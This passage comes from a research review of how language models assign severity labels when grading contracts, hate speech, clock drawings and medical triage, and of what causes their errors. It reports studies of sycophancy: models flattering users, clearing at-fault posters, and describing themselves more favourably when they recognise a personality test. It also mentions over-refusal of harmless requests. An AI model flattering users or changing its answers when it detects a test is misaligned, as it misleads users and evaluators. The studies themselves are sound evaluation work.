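Some of the disputed posts are hard cases. One reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy, and the human readers placed it in a pro-Russian narrative about Western sanctions. But the prompt had described neutral narratives as factual updates that assign no blame, so someone applying it literally could reasonably choose "neutral".

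The design also makes the size of the bias hard to judge. The human readers corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of labelling the posts afresh, so they knew the model's answer. Most of the posts that took a side were pro-Russian, so a model that missed pro-Russian subtext would produce the same result as a model that avoided taking sides. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the model also called pro-Ukrainian posts neutral.

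Rogers and Zhang then gave the same posts and prompt to the open models Llama-2, Mistral, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon to test whether safety training was responsible for the neutral labels. In earlier work with prompts that invited stereotypes, Llama-2 had refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon. All four labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral, and the models that had refused more often also chose neutral more often.

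The differences were small, however. Falcon, which often completed the stereotypes, was nearly as neutral as Llama-2. If strong safety training were the main cause, the two should have differed much more. The matching order is only weak support for the safety-training account, because two rankings of four models match by chance one time in 24.

The models also agreed on individual posts less than their totals suggest. Rogers and Zhang print the labels for five posts that human readers had called pro-Russian, and all four models agreed on only one. Falcon labelled two of the five pro-Ukrainian, which is a misreading rather than neutrality.

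Hedging means expressing less commitment than the evidence supports. When a model hedges only in its wording, the confusion matrix does not change, because it records only the label. A model can also explain a danger frankly but give a label or recommendation that is too mild. The news site DHInsights reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, described the danger in a case of early respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait.

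Hedged wording is hard to separate from a mild label when the label itself is hedged. The middle category in the terms-of-service scale is "potentially unfair", so a model that writes "this clause could be unfair" has hedged and also practically named that category.

A refusal gives no label, so it needs its own column in the matrix. Partial refusals are harder to place. Falcon, for example, sometimes completed an offensive prompt and then added that the topic was controversial. If a grading model gave a label and then added a similar disclaimer, researchers would have to decide whether to count the label.

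Excluding answers in the wrong format raises a similar problem. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, had seven models assess 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital and excluded unusable answers. The excluded share ranged from 2.1% for one version of GPT-5 to 9.6% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek agreed most closely with the physicians on urgency, but part of that lead could come from excluding those cases.

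### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

The clearest test of central tendency in language models uses drawings from a dementia screening test, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 such drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). There were 100 drawings at each level except level 0, which had 97. Because 0 is the worst score, a score that is too high understates the impairment.

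GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 worst drawings and a 4 to 60 of the 100 best. Simple leniency can't explain this, because the model scored the best drawings too harshly as well as the worst too mildly. The next table compares the language models with a vision model that the researchers trained on drawings from the same survey. The last two columns use the screening rule, which counts a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment.

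| Rater | Mean absolute error | Within one level | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 72% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 69% |

Roughly six in ten errors went towards the centre for both GPT-5 and the trained model, although Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors lean that way more. Errors towards the centre made up 34.0% of all GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the trained model's, but GPT-5 also made more errors altogether. The published averages imply that it gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings, and the trained model to about 42%. GPT-5's scores were also only slightly more compressed, with its average score rising a little less steeply with the true score than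 the trained model's did (a difference in slope of 0.049).

GPT-5's accuracy at each level is stronger evidence of middle-of-the-scale scoring. It correctly scored 35% of the worst drawings, 22% of the best and about half of those in between. Random errors would have made it more accurate at the extremes than in the middle.

The errors at the two ends of the scale seem to have different causes, though. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that deserved a 0 but to only 2 of those that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two apart but was too strict about what counted as a 0. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. It apparently drew the line between 4 and 5 differently from the human scorers, and the prompt did little to distinguish the two scores, describing a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction". Zhang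 and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that GPT-5 can use the top score but withholds it. However, a model that recognised the best drawings and withheld 5s would still give most of its few 5s to those drawings.

A second experiment fits this reading. The researchers added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level. Accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the best drawings but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. The examples helped much more where the model had misjudged the boundary than where it already ranked the drawings correctly.

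To test whether GPT-5 was avoiding serious medical verdicts, Zhang and colleagues removed the clinical language from the prompt and presented the task as a check of image quality. Accuracy barely changed on the worst drawings, at 37%, and fell to 5% on the best, so caution about medicine does not explain the pattern. GPT-5 showed the same two-sided pattern on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

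In screening, a tendency to score towards the middle can cause over-labelling. The midpoint of the scale is 2.5 and the screening rule flags scores up to 3, so a model that scores good drawings too close to the middle will flag some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 72% of the unimpaired drawings and gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 best. A clinic using it would get too many alarms, even though scoring towards the middle also makes the worst drawings look less impaired than they are.

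### Favourite scores of model judges

Researchers also use language models to grade other models' answers, usually for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues cite *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that such judges avoid extreme ratings, but the results are more varied.

Li and colleagues compared the scores of five models with human scores on two sets of answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the answers. Mistral-Small gave a 4 more often than people did, and GPT-4o also tended to give a 4. These models' scores therefore clustered at or near the generous end of the scale, not in the middle.

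The scores each judge favoured were fairly stable. Every judge except Qwen3-8B kept roughly the same overall distribution when the score descriptions were listed from 5 down to 1, and when letters or Roman numerals replaced the numbers. Individual scores were less stable. Reversing the list changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one of the sets and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Sample answers had a larger effect. When the prompt included one with a stated score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to give a similar score to the answer they graded next.

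These results suggest that each model has its own label prior, a tendency to give certain scores before it takes the text into account. They do not show which answers a judge overrated. A judge that is lenient about quality is also not necessarily lenient about harm, where the lenient label is a low one.

### Separating the rater from the question

A model that rarely labels comments as calling for genocide may be a lenient rater, or it may have been given few comments that do. Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, estimates the rater's threshold and the difficulty of the question together. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied it to nine language models and to a collection of 50,070 social-media comments labelled by 11,143 people. The annotators answered ten questions, or items, about each comment, from its general sentiment to whether it called for violence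 or genocide.

The method models the choice between two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(probability of the harsher answer / probability of the milder one) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the item, α the rater's reluctance to flag, and τ the added difficulty of that particular answer. Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", a name that is easy to misread because a rater with a high α gives milder labels.

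The separation works because every rater answers many items about many comments. A rater who is mild on everything gets a higher estimate of α, while an item on which all raters are mild gets a higher estimate of δ. In an invented example, a comment has a θ of 1, an item has a δ of 2, and a typical rater has α and τ at 0. The sum is −1, which gives a 27% chance of the harsher answer. For a rater with an α of −1, the sum is 0 and the chance is 50%.

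All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had a lower α than the median human, which means they flagged hatefulness more readily overall. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag it less readily (correlation 0.52).

The pattern varied by item. Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each model-item pair, and 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to label a comment as hate speech in general, but they were generally less likely than expected to endorse the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

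"Expected" here means relative to the model's own average. In the invented example, a rater with an α of −1 and a correction of +1 on the genocide item is back at 27%, the same as the typical human. The corrections therefore show that the models use a higher threshold for the gravest items than they do on average, but not that they under-label those items compared with people.

A scale built from the models' answers alone also suggests that they have a higher threshold than people for the most extreme descriptions, because the three gravest items were much further apart on it than on the human scale. The models nevertheless ranked the comments by hatefulness almost as people did (rank correlation 0.92). Sachdeva and Boudol conclude from the largest disagreements that the models read the grave items more literally than people do and apply the general label more broadly. Literal reading would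 produce a high threshold even without any reluctance to accuse.

The models also used the answer scale inconsistently on the most severe items. "Strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree", but the estimated thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide did not rise in order. The models still agreed well with one another about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76), so agreement among models does not prove that they use a scale properly.

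Most of the models also became more reluctant to flag when the question about genocide came first and the one about sentiment came last. The shift was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models, and for GPT-OSS 120B it cut the odds of a harsher answer by almost half.

### Urgency and risk in medicine

Medical triage resembles harm grading in having an ordered scale and a top category with serious consequences. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases, presented each under 16 conditions, and compared ChatGPT Health's 960 answers with the urgency levels three physicians assigned.

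ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, rating them less urgent than the physicians did. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), adds that it over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases and did well on the two levels in between. The summary in epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) could mislead readers because it presents 35% and 48% as if they were error rates, when they are the shares of non-urgent and emergency cases that the tool rated correctly.

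The 52% and 65% don't by themselves establish a leaning toward the middle, because they come from the two ends of the scale, where errors can only go inward. The better results in the middle are evidence of one, because random errors would have made the ends the easiest levels. One of the study's peer reviewers called the pattern central tendency bias.

Reluctance to declare an emergency can't be the whole explanation, however. According to epocrates, the tool correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but under-triaged emerging respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. If the tool generally avoided the top label, it should have under-triaged strokes as well. Playing down the symptoms also shifted the advice strongly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7), and messages pointing users to crisis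 help appeared inconsistently in cases of suicidal thoughts.

Newer general-purpose models made fewer errors in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on questions about breathing problems, though its cases and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study. Each model gave 150 answers, 50 of them about high-risk cases.

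| Model | High-risk cases under-triaged | Other cases under-triaged | All cases over-triaged | No explicit recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 8 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 | 6 of 100 | 10 of 150 | 3 of 150 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 100 | 11 of 150 | 6 of 150 |

ChatGPT-5.5 erred upwards about as often as downwards. It under-triaged a larger share of the high-risk cases than of the others, but an even-handed rater would do the same, because urgent cases leave more room to err downwards. Grok 4.1 seems to favour milder ratings, with 20 errors downwards and 11 upwards. An older version, Grok 3, erred the other way in the paediatric study, where it over-triaged 36% of the children, moving 172 of them from level 3 to level 2.

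A model's leaning on one scale is a poor guide to its leaning on another, even when both questions are in the same prompt and about the same patients. Nedos and colleagues asked each model for an urgency level and for a decision on whether to admit the patient to hospital. Each of the seven models rated patients as more urgent, on average, than the physicians had. But the reasoning version of GPT-5 missed more admissions than it wrongly recommended, and the faster version identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians had admitted. Qwen and DeepSeek wrongly recommended admission three to five times as often as they missed one.

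The highest recall for urgent cases comes from *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on 200 cases at each of five levels. With a conversation between nurse and patient added to the medical record, the model recognised 94.5% of the high-urgency cases, and under-triage of those cases was 92% lower than with the record alone. But GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations from a prompt that included the gold level and a description of how patients at that level behave. At level 1, for example, the patient might be unconscious or barely responsive. The conversations may have revealed the correct level, so the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 would under-triage real patients.

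## Do models trained on web text avoid accusatory language?

To explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash so rarely called a contract clause "clearly unfair", Ioannou and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on public web pages may learn to avoid accusatory or critical language. The argument has four steps:

1. Public web text seldom accuses anyone outright.
2. A model trained on that text learns the same reluctance.
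3. The reluctance affects the labels the model picks as well as the sentences it writes.
4. The model therefore gives the most severe label less often than the annotators do.

There is direct evidence that chat models write more softly than people do. But that evidence doesn't show that the softness comes from web text, and at least one very large web forum is full of accusations. The link between soft wording and mild labels is also weak. When researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge personal disputes, it blamed people more often than human readers did.

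### The personality study behind the claim

Ioannou and colleagues word the suggestion cautiously, but in their discussion they present it as a finding of earlier research. In the study they cite, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), models described their own personalities and did not judge anyone else's conduct.

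Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models answered each item on a five-point scale. The researchers varied the number of questions in each prompt and started a new session for each batch, so a model could not see its earlier answers. As the batches grew, GPT-4 described itself more favourably.

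| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average change of 1.2 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to models recognising the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. Rewording and reordering the questions made little difference. Reversing all the items, so that a high score became the unflattering answer, reduced the change to 0.54 standard deviations. Because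 some of the change remained, a habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain all of it.

All eight models in the comparison shifted in the flattering direction. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, scores shifted by 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Both Llama models were trained on large amounts of web text, so exposure to the web can't by itself explain the fivefold difference between them. Later models still describe themselves favourably on most traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, against 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04, but scored slightly below the human average for extraversion.

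Unlike a contract-grading task, the survey has no text to grade and no gold label. Its effect sizes measure how much the answers change between two ways of asking, rather than error. Applying the result to contract clauses means assuming that a model that rates itself too favorably will also rate others too leniently.

That assumption is somewhat plausible for agreeableness, since an agreeable person may dislike accusing people, but social desirability can also favour the harsh answer. Most people approve of condemning a racist comment, and all nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human annotator. Siding with a consumer against a company's small print is also respectable. In addition, a model's description of itself may not predict its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* compared the two and reports a dissociation.

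Salecha and colleagues did not test what causes the bias, and they leave the roles of training data and preference tuning to future work. Two of them later discussed the cause in *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Johannes Eichstaedt thought the models had seen the behaviour in their training data and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had then encouraged it. Aadesh Salecha found it hard to attribute the bias to one phase of training but suspected the choice of training data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) puts more weight on later training, calling the bias unsurprising in models fine-tuned to be helpful and avoid offence. None of these sources singles out a lack of accusatory language on the web as a cause.

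### How much the web accuses

One objection to the first step is that people often accuse one another online. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", which has over 22 million subscribers, users describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the comments that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) analyses, 63% of verdicts were "not the asshole" and 27% were "you're the asshole".

Most of the verdicts in the seemingly lenient 63% also blame someone. The forum has a separate code, "no assholes here", for disputes in which nobody did wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) translates the codes into plain categories, and "not the asshole" becomes "other at fault". On that reading, the great majority of the forum's verdicts accuse either the person who posted or the person they fell out with. *Controversy and Group Certainty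 Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes one dataset from the forum with 625,000 human evaluations of 32,000 disputes.

Abusive language is also easy to find on ordinary web pages. For *What's Taboo for You?*, a study of how models rephrase offensive text, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) searched a large corpus of English web text for 599 expressions, many of them slurs. They took at most 45 sentences for each and collected 23,347 in total, an average of 39 per expression.

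Neither example shows how common accusations are on the web as a whole. A forum that exists to assign blame is unusual, and a slur is not the same as an accusation. Shops, encyclopaedias and companies' terms of service mostly use neutral or promotional language. Developers also commonly filter web pages before pretraining, which may remove some of the most hostile text. The relevant figure is the share of a model's training text that is accusatory, which Ioannou and colleagues do not estimate.

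Even if accusations were rare in web text, that would not show that models trained on it avoid them. In pretraining, a model learns where accusations occur as well as how common they are. If someone posts on Reddit that they sold their sister's bicycle without asking, a good model should predict replies that blame them, even if most web pages contain no blame.

Web text would suppress the severe label only if it were mild in contexts that resemble the grading prompt. Writing about consumer law might be one such context, since lawyers have reason to say that a term "may be unfair" until a court has ruled on it. This narrower hypothesis is more plausible than a general shortage of accusation online, and it would be easier to test, because researchers could count how often legal pages call a term plainly unfair.

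### Softened paraphrases and cautious answers

Ferrara and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model tones down harsh language. They asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each of their web sentences three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of 70,041 requests. Ten linguists, all native English speakers, then graded a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale, without knowing which were which.

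The table shows how often a paraphrase stayed at the same level as its original and how far paraphrases moved on average. The last column shows how far they would move on average if levels were chosen at random.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average movement | Movement if levels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 | +1.5 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 | +0.5 |
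| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 | −1.5 |

At every level, the paraphrases were milder than expected by chance. The informal sentences are the best evidence because they had more room to become harsher than milder, yet on average they became milder. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite and only about 3% became taboo. In one example, a slur that the writer had used as a greeting became "individual".

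This softening is hard to explain as an imitation of the web, because the harsher sentences came from the web and GPT-4o mini made them milder. It may have imitated some other kind of web text, such as edited prose, in response to the word "paraphrase". Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to alignment training, the later training that teaches a model to avoid harmful language, but they did not test any model from before that stage.

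They also had six small open models grade the same sentences. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Ministral had an F1 of only 0.05 for "taboo". As with BERT on the commercial contracts, tact can't explain every such failure, because two word-counting classifiers trained directly on the linguists' labels scored zero. The experiment can't show whether a model that softens its writing also picks milder labels, because GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases and did none of the grading.

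Models are cautious in other kinds of writing too, though not always by withholding judgement. For *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) asked eight models 526 of the most controversial questions from various Reddit forums. The models tended to answer the riskiest questions, those with high moderation scores, with refusals or normative language. Their tone was less consistent on questions that were controversial but less risky. Normative language tells people what is right or wrong, so if that habit carried over to labels, it could just as well lead to over-labelling.

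The contrast with people is clearest in personal advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues' *Social Sycophancy* (2025) compared eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with human replies. Sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery, and the paper extends the term to anything that protects a user's self-image. The models used indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions, in 87% of replies, while people used it in 20%. GPT-4o used it in 98% and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lowest of the eight, in 55%.

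However, a suggestion can be good manners rather than a failure to judge. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, criticises this way of scoring replies because it counts warmth towards the score. A gentle reply can still tell users that they behaved badly.

A second study by the same group, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence of withheld judgement. It gave 11 models 6,560 statements in which users described potentially harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. The headline figure is that the models endorsed the action in 47% of replies, but this counts only replies that took an explicit position. A typical model gave only 1,432 of these, which implies that about four in five replies neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Some of these neutral replies may be reasonable,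 since the users had not asked for a verdict, and the study has no human replies to these statements for comparison.

### Verdicts on everyday disputes

The posts from "Am I the Asshole" are a closer test of the third step, because models and people judge the same conduct. *Social Sycophancy* used 2,000 posts in which the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 in which it did not. Each model judged every post twice, once by choosing one of the two verdicts and once by giving open-ended advice. GPT-4o then judged whether the advice faulted the poster at all.

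The share of posters blamed in the next table is calculated from the two error rates. A model that blamed posters as often as humans did would have a share of 50%.

| Model | At-fault posters cleared | Other posters blamed | Share of all posters blamed | At-fault posters cleared in free advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 27% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 13% | 29% | 34% |
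| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 14% | 35% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 65% | 26% |

Five of the eight models clearly blamed posters too rarely. GPT-4o is the clearest case, since it cleared half of the posters who were at fault and almost never blamed those who weren't. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral 7B blamed about as many posters as people did, but often the wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed far too many.

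Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided the severe label in the contract test, but in the dispute test it blamed 47% of the posters whom people had cleared. A general aversion to accusing should have shown up in the dispute test, where a harsh verdict meant calling the user a rude name. Because that test had only two verdicts, it can't rule out a reluctance to use the most extreme of several grades. But that would be a habit in using scales rather than a learned distaste for accusatory language.

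The other models' verdicts are ambiguous evidence of a distaste for accusatory language, because clearing the poster usually means blaming someone else. A better test is to present the same dispute from each side. Wang (2026) explains in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that, in both versions, a sycophantic model sides with whoever is telling the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a result from Cheng's group in which models did this in nearly half of the cases. Such a model will blame someone, as long as that person isn't the one asking. In contract grading the accused is a company, so this kind of sycophancy should not make the model lenient.

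The best-known figure on the subject doesn't show whether models are lenient or just judge poorly either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested cleared the poster in 51% of 2,000 disputes, on average. Human verdicts had gone against the poster in all of them, so a model could err only by being too kind, and random guessing would have cleared 50%. The earlier study is more informative because it also included 2,000 posts where the human verdict favoured the poster, which show that its error rates for GPT-4o could not come from guessing.

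The human verdicts have weaknesses as well. Cheng, Yu and colleagues treated the top comment as the correct answer, and they note that some researchers think the forum clears too many people while other critics find it too harsh. The models' errors also varied with who was in the story, which a uniform reluctance to accuse would not explain. The models wrongly cleared at-fault posters more often than average when a post mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and correctly judged them at fault more often when it mentioned a wife or girlfriend.

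### From soft wording to mild labels

Across the eight models in the table, the rate at which a model cleared people in free advice is only weakly correlated (0.16) with the rate at which it cleared them when choosing a verdict, and without Gemini the correlation is negative. If a reluctance to accuse carried over from writing to labelling, the two rates should rise together. Llama 3 8B cleared 65% of at-fault posters when it had to pick a verdict but only 38% in free advice, while Llama 4 Scout cleared 34% when picking a verdict and 49% in free advice. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate. The scoring of free advice also counted any admission of fault as blame, but that rule was the same for every model, so it does not obviously explain why their order changed so much.

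Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that verdicts depended on how they asked. They gave 2,939 recent posts from the same forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5. Small edits to a post, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's own vocabulary, altered 24.3%.

Changing the instructions mattered more than either. On a sample of 1,200 posts and edited versions, prompts that requested the same labels but arranged the task differently produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Across all three set-ups, one of which gave the model no instructions and let it reply freely, 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same. A model that softens its advice under one prompt may therefore not pick a mild label under another.

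The same study also casts doubt on the idea that models simply defer to the user. Adding a line in which narrators defended their own conduct often made the models blame them more. Adding a line saying that other people disapproved also increased the blame.

In the contract test, Gemini answered with a number, so it did not have to write anything accusatory. A tendency to avoid accusatory words might still affect the answer indirectly, because the model links the number to the phrase beside it in the prompt. Researchers could check this by keeping the grades but changing their names. If Gemini used the top grade much more often when the prompt called it "category C" and defined it by legal effect, the original wording would be a likely cause. Otherwise, how the model interprets the scale or a preference for certain answers would be a more likely explanation.

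### Pretraining or later training

Every model in the personality, paraphrase and dispute studies had further training after pretraining, which could also change how readily a model condemns something. So even if a model were shown to be reluctant to accuse, we could not conclude that it learned this from web text.

Some evidence points to this later training. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of preference data. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. Training a model on these preferences rewards indirectness, whatever the model learned from the web. The researchers did not measure whether the preferred answers also blamed people less, so the result does not show that such training changes a model's verdicts. The preference data could also have strengthened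 a habit the model had already learned from web text.

The decisive test would be to give the same texts and severity labels to a pretrained model and its tuned version. In the contract test, annotators labeled about 17% of the clauses clearly unfair, while Gemini used that label for fewer than 1% under the basic prompt. If a pretrained model also used it for fewer than 1%, the later training could not be the main cause. If the pretrained model used it for about 17% and its tuned version for 1%, that would be strong evidence against the web explanation.

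A pretrained model may not follow instructions, so the researchers would have to show both versions the same worked examples, with each label appearing equally often, and compare the probabilities of the permitted answers. They would also need to check accuracy on each clause, because a pretrained model that labelled at random would often use the severe label without recognising severity. *The Personality Illusion* follows models through the stages of training, but it tracks the traits they report about themselves.

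Evidence that under-labelling comes from pretraining would not show that the scarcity of accusations in web text causes it. The model might instead be underconfident or misinterpret the labels. To test the effect of accusatory text, researchers could pretrain small models on two versions of the same corpus, one with accusatory passages and one with most of them removed, and have both grade the same clauses. If the web explanation is right, the model trained on fewer accusations should use the severe label less, even if both models distinguish the worst clauses from the rest equally well.

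## Instruction tuning and preference training: under-labelling in some models, over-labelling in others

Training after pretraining could explain why some models grade harm too mildly and, equally, why others grade it too harshly. In their study of abusive language, Zhang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning leads models to under-label abuse and that preference training leads them to over-label it. Their averages fit this account, but their results on individual datasets fit it much less well. In later studies, the direction of the error also changes with the texts, the labels and the prompt, sometimes for the same model.

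### Two explanations for opposite errors

Zhang and colleagues tested four models that are several generations old. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML had instruction tuning only, while LLaMA 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model classified posts from four English datasets as abusive or not abusive. The paper reports relative prediction bias, which can be very large when a label is rare, so the table below converts it into the share of posts each model labelled abusive.

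| Dataset | Annotators | Flan-T5 | OPT-IML | LLaMA 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-Comments (toxic comments) | 8% | 5% | 17% | 49% | 15% |
| HASOC (hateful or offensive posts) | 25% | 19% | 10% | 26% | 27% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 28% | 17% | 15% | 36% | 29% |
| HatEval (hate against women and immigrants) | 43% | 43% | 20% | 49% | 36% |

Flan-T5 and OPT-IML each used the abusive label too rarely on three of the four datasets. LLaMA 2-Chat used it too often on all four, and GPT-3.5 used it too often on three, though only slightly on two of those.

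Zhang and colleagues attribute the first pair's under-labelling to the examples used in instruction tuning. These include abuse datasets in which most posts are harmless, so a model may learn that "harmless" is usually the right answer. They attribute the second pair's over-labelling to preference training that rewards safety, which may teach a model to flag anything suspicious. They note that LLaMA 2-Chat refused more harmless requests when its developers trained it on more safety data.

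Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither, because it did not compare any model before and after a stage of training. The four models differed in size and training data, and the study used the prompt and sampling settings that had worked best for each.

The averages also depend heavily on Civil-Comments, where abuse was rare. On average, GPT-3.5 used the abusive label 21% too often with that dataset included and 1% too rarely without it. LLaMA 2-Chat used the label 139% too often with the dataset and 16% too often without it. The evidence for the general claim about preference training therefore comes mostly from LLaMA 2-Chat.

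OPT-IML labelled between 10% and 20% of posts abusive on every dataset, although the true share ranged from 8% to 43%. It therefore over-labelled where abuse was rare and under-labelled where it was common, rather than being too mild throughout. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, this narrow range could well come from training data in which most posts are harmless.

A later survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), describes the direction of these errors as consistent across datasets and prompts. The results do not support so strong a claim. OPT-IML used the toxic label more than twice as often as the annotators on Civil-Comments, and GPT-3.5 used the hate label 16% too rarely on HatEval.

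### The same mix of labels on different data

Two other datasets in the study, Davidson-2017 and HateXplain, have three labels: normal, offensive and hate speech. GPT-3.5 used "hate speech" 89% too often on Davidson-2017 and 57% too rarely on HateXplain, so a result from one dataset isn't enough to tell whether the model is generally too harsh or too mild.

Zhang and colleagues do not publish the share of posts that received each label, but multiplying the annotators' share by one plus the bias gives it. Annotators labelled 5.8% of posts as hate speech in Davidson-2017 and 30.9% in HateXplain, so the calculation gives 5.8% × 1.89 = 11% for Davidson-2017 and 30.9% × 0.43 = 13% for HateXplain. The next table gives the results for every label and model.

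| Dataset | Rater | Normal | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson-2017 | Annotators | 17% | 77% | 6% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 77% | 11% |
| | LLaMA 2-Chat | 17% | 73% | 9% |
| | Flan-T5 | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| | OPT-IML | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| HateXplain | Annotators | 41% | 29% | 31% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 12% | 74% | 13% |
| | LLaMA 2-Chat | 11% | 43% | 46% |
| | Flan-T5 | 30% | 19% | 50% |
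| | OPT-IML | 59% | 14% | 26% |

The HateXplain figures correct an apparent swap in the paper's results tables, which give the annotators' shares as 40.6% offensive and 28.5% normal. One of the paper's prompts gives 40.6% as the share of normal posts. With the numbers as printed, GPT-3.5's "offensive" labels would also add up to 106% of the posts, while with the numbers exchanged its three labels add up to 100%.

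GPT-3.5 labelled both datasets in nearly the same proportions, about 12% normal, 75% offensive and 12% hate speech, but the annotators' proportions differed between the two. The model therefore over-used the hate speech label on the dataset where annotators had used it rarely and under-used it on the one where they had used it often.

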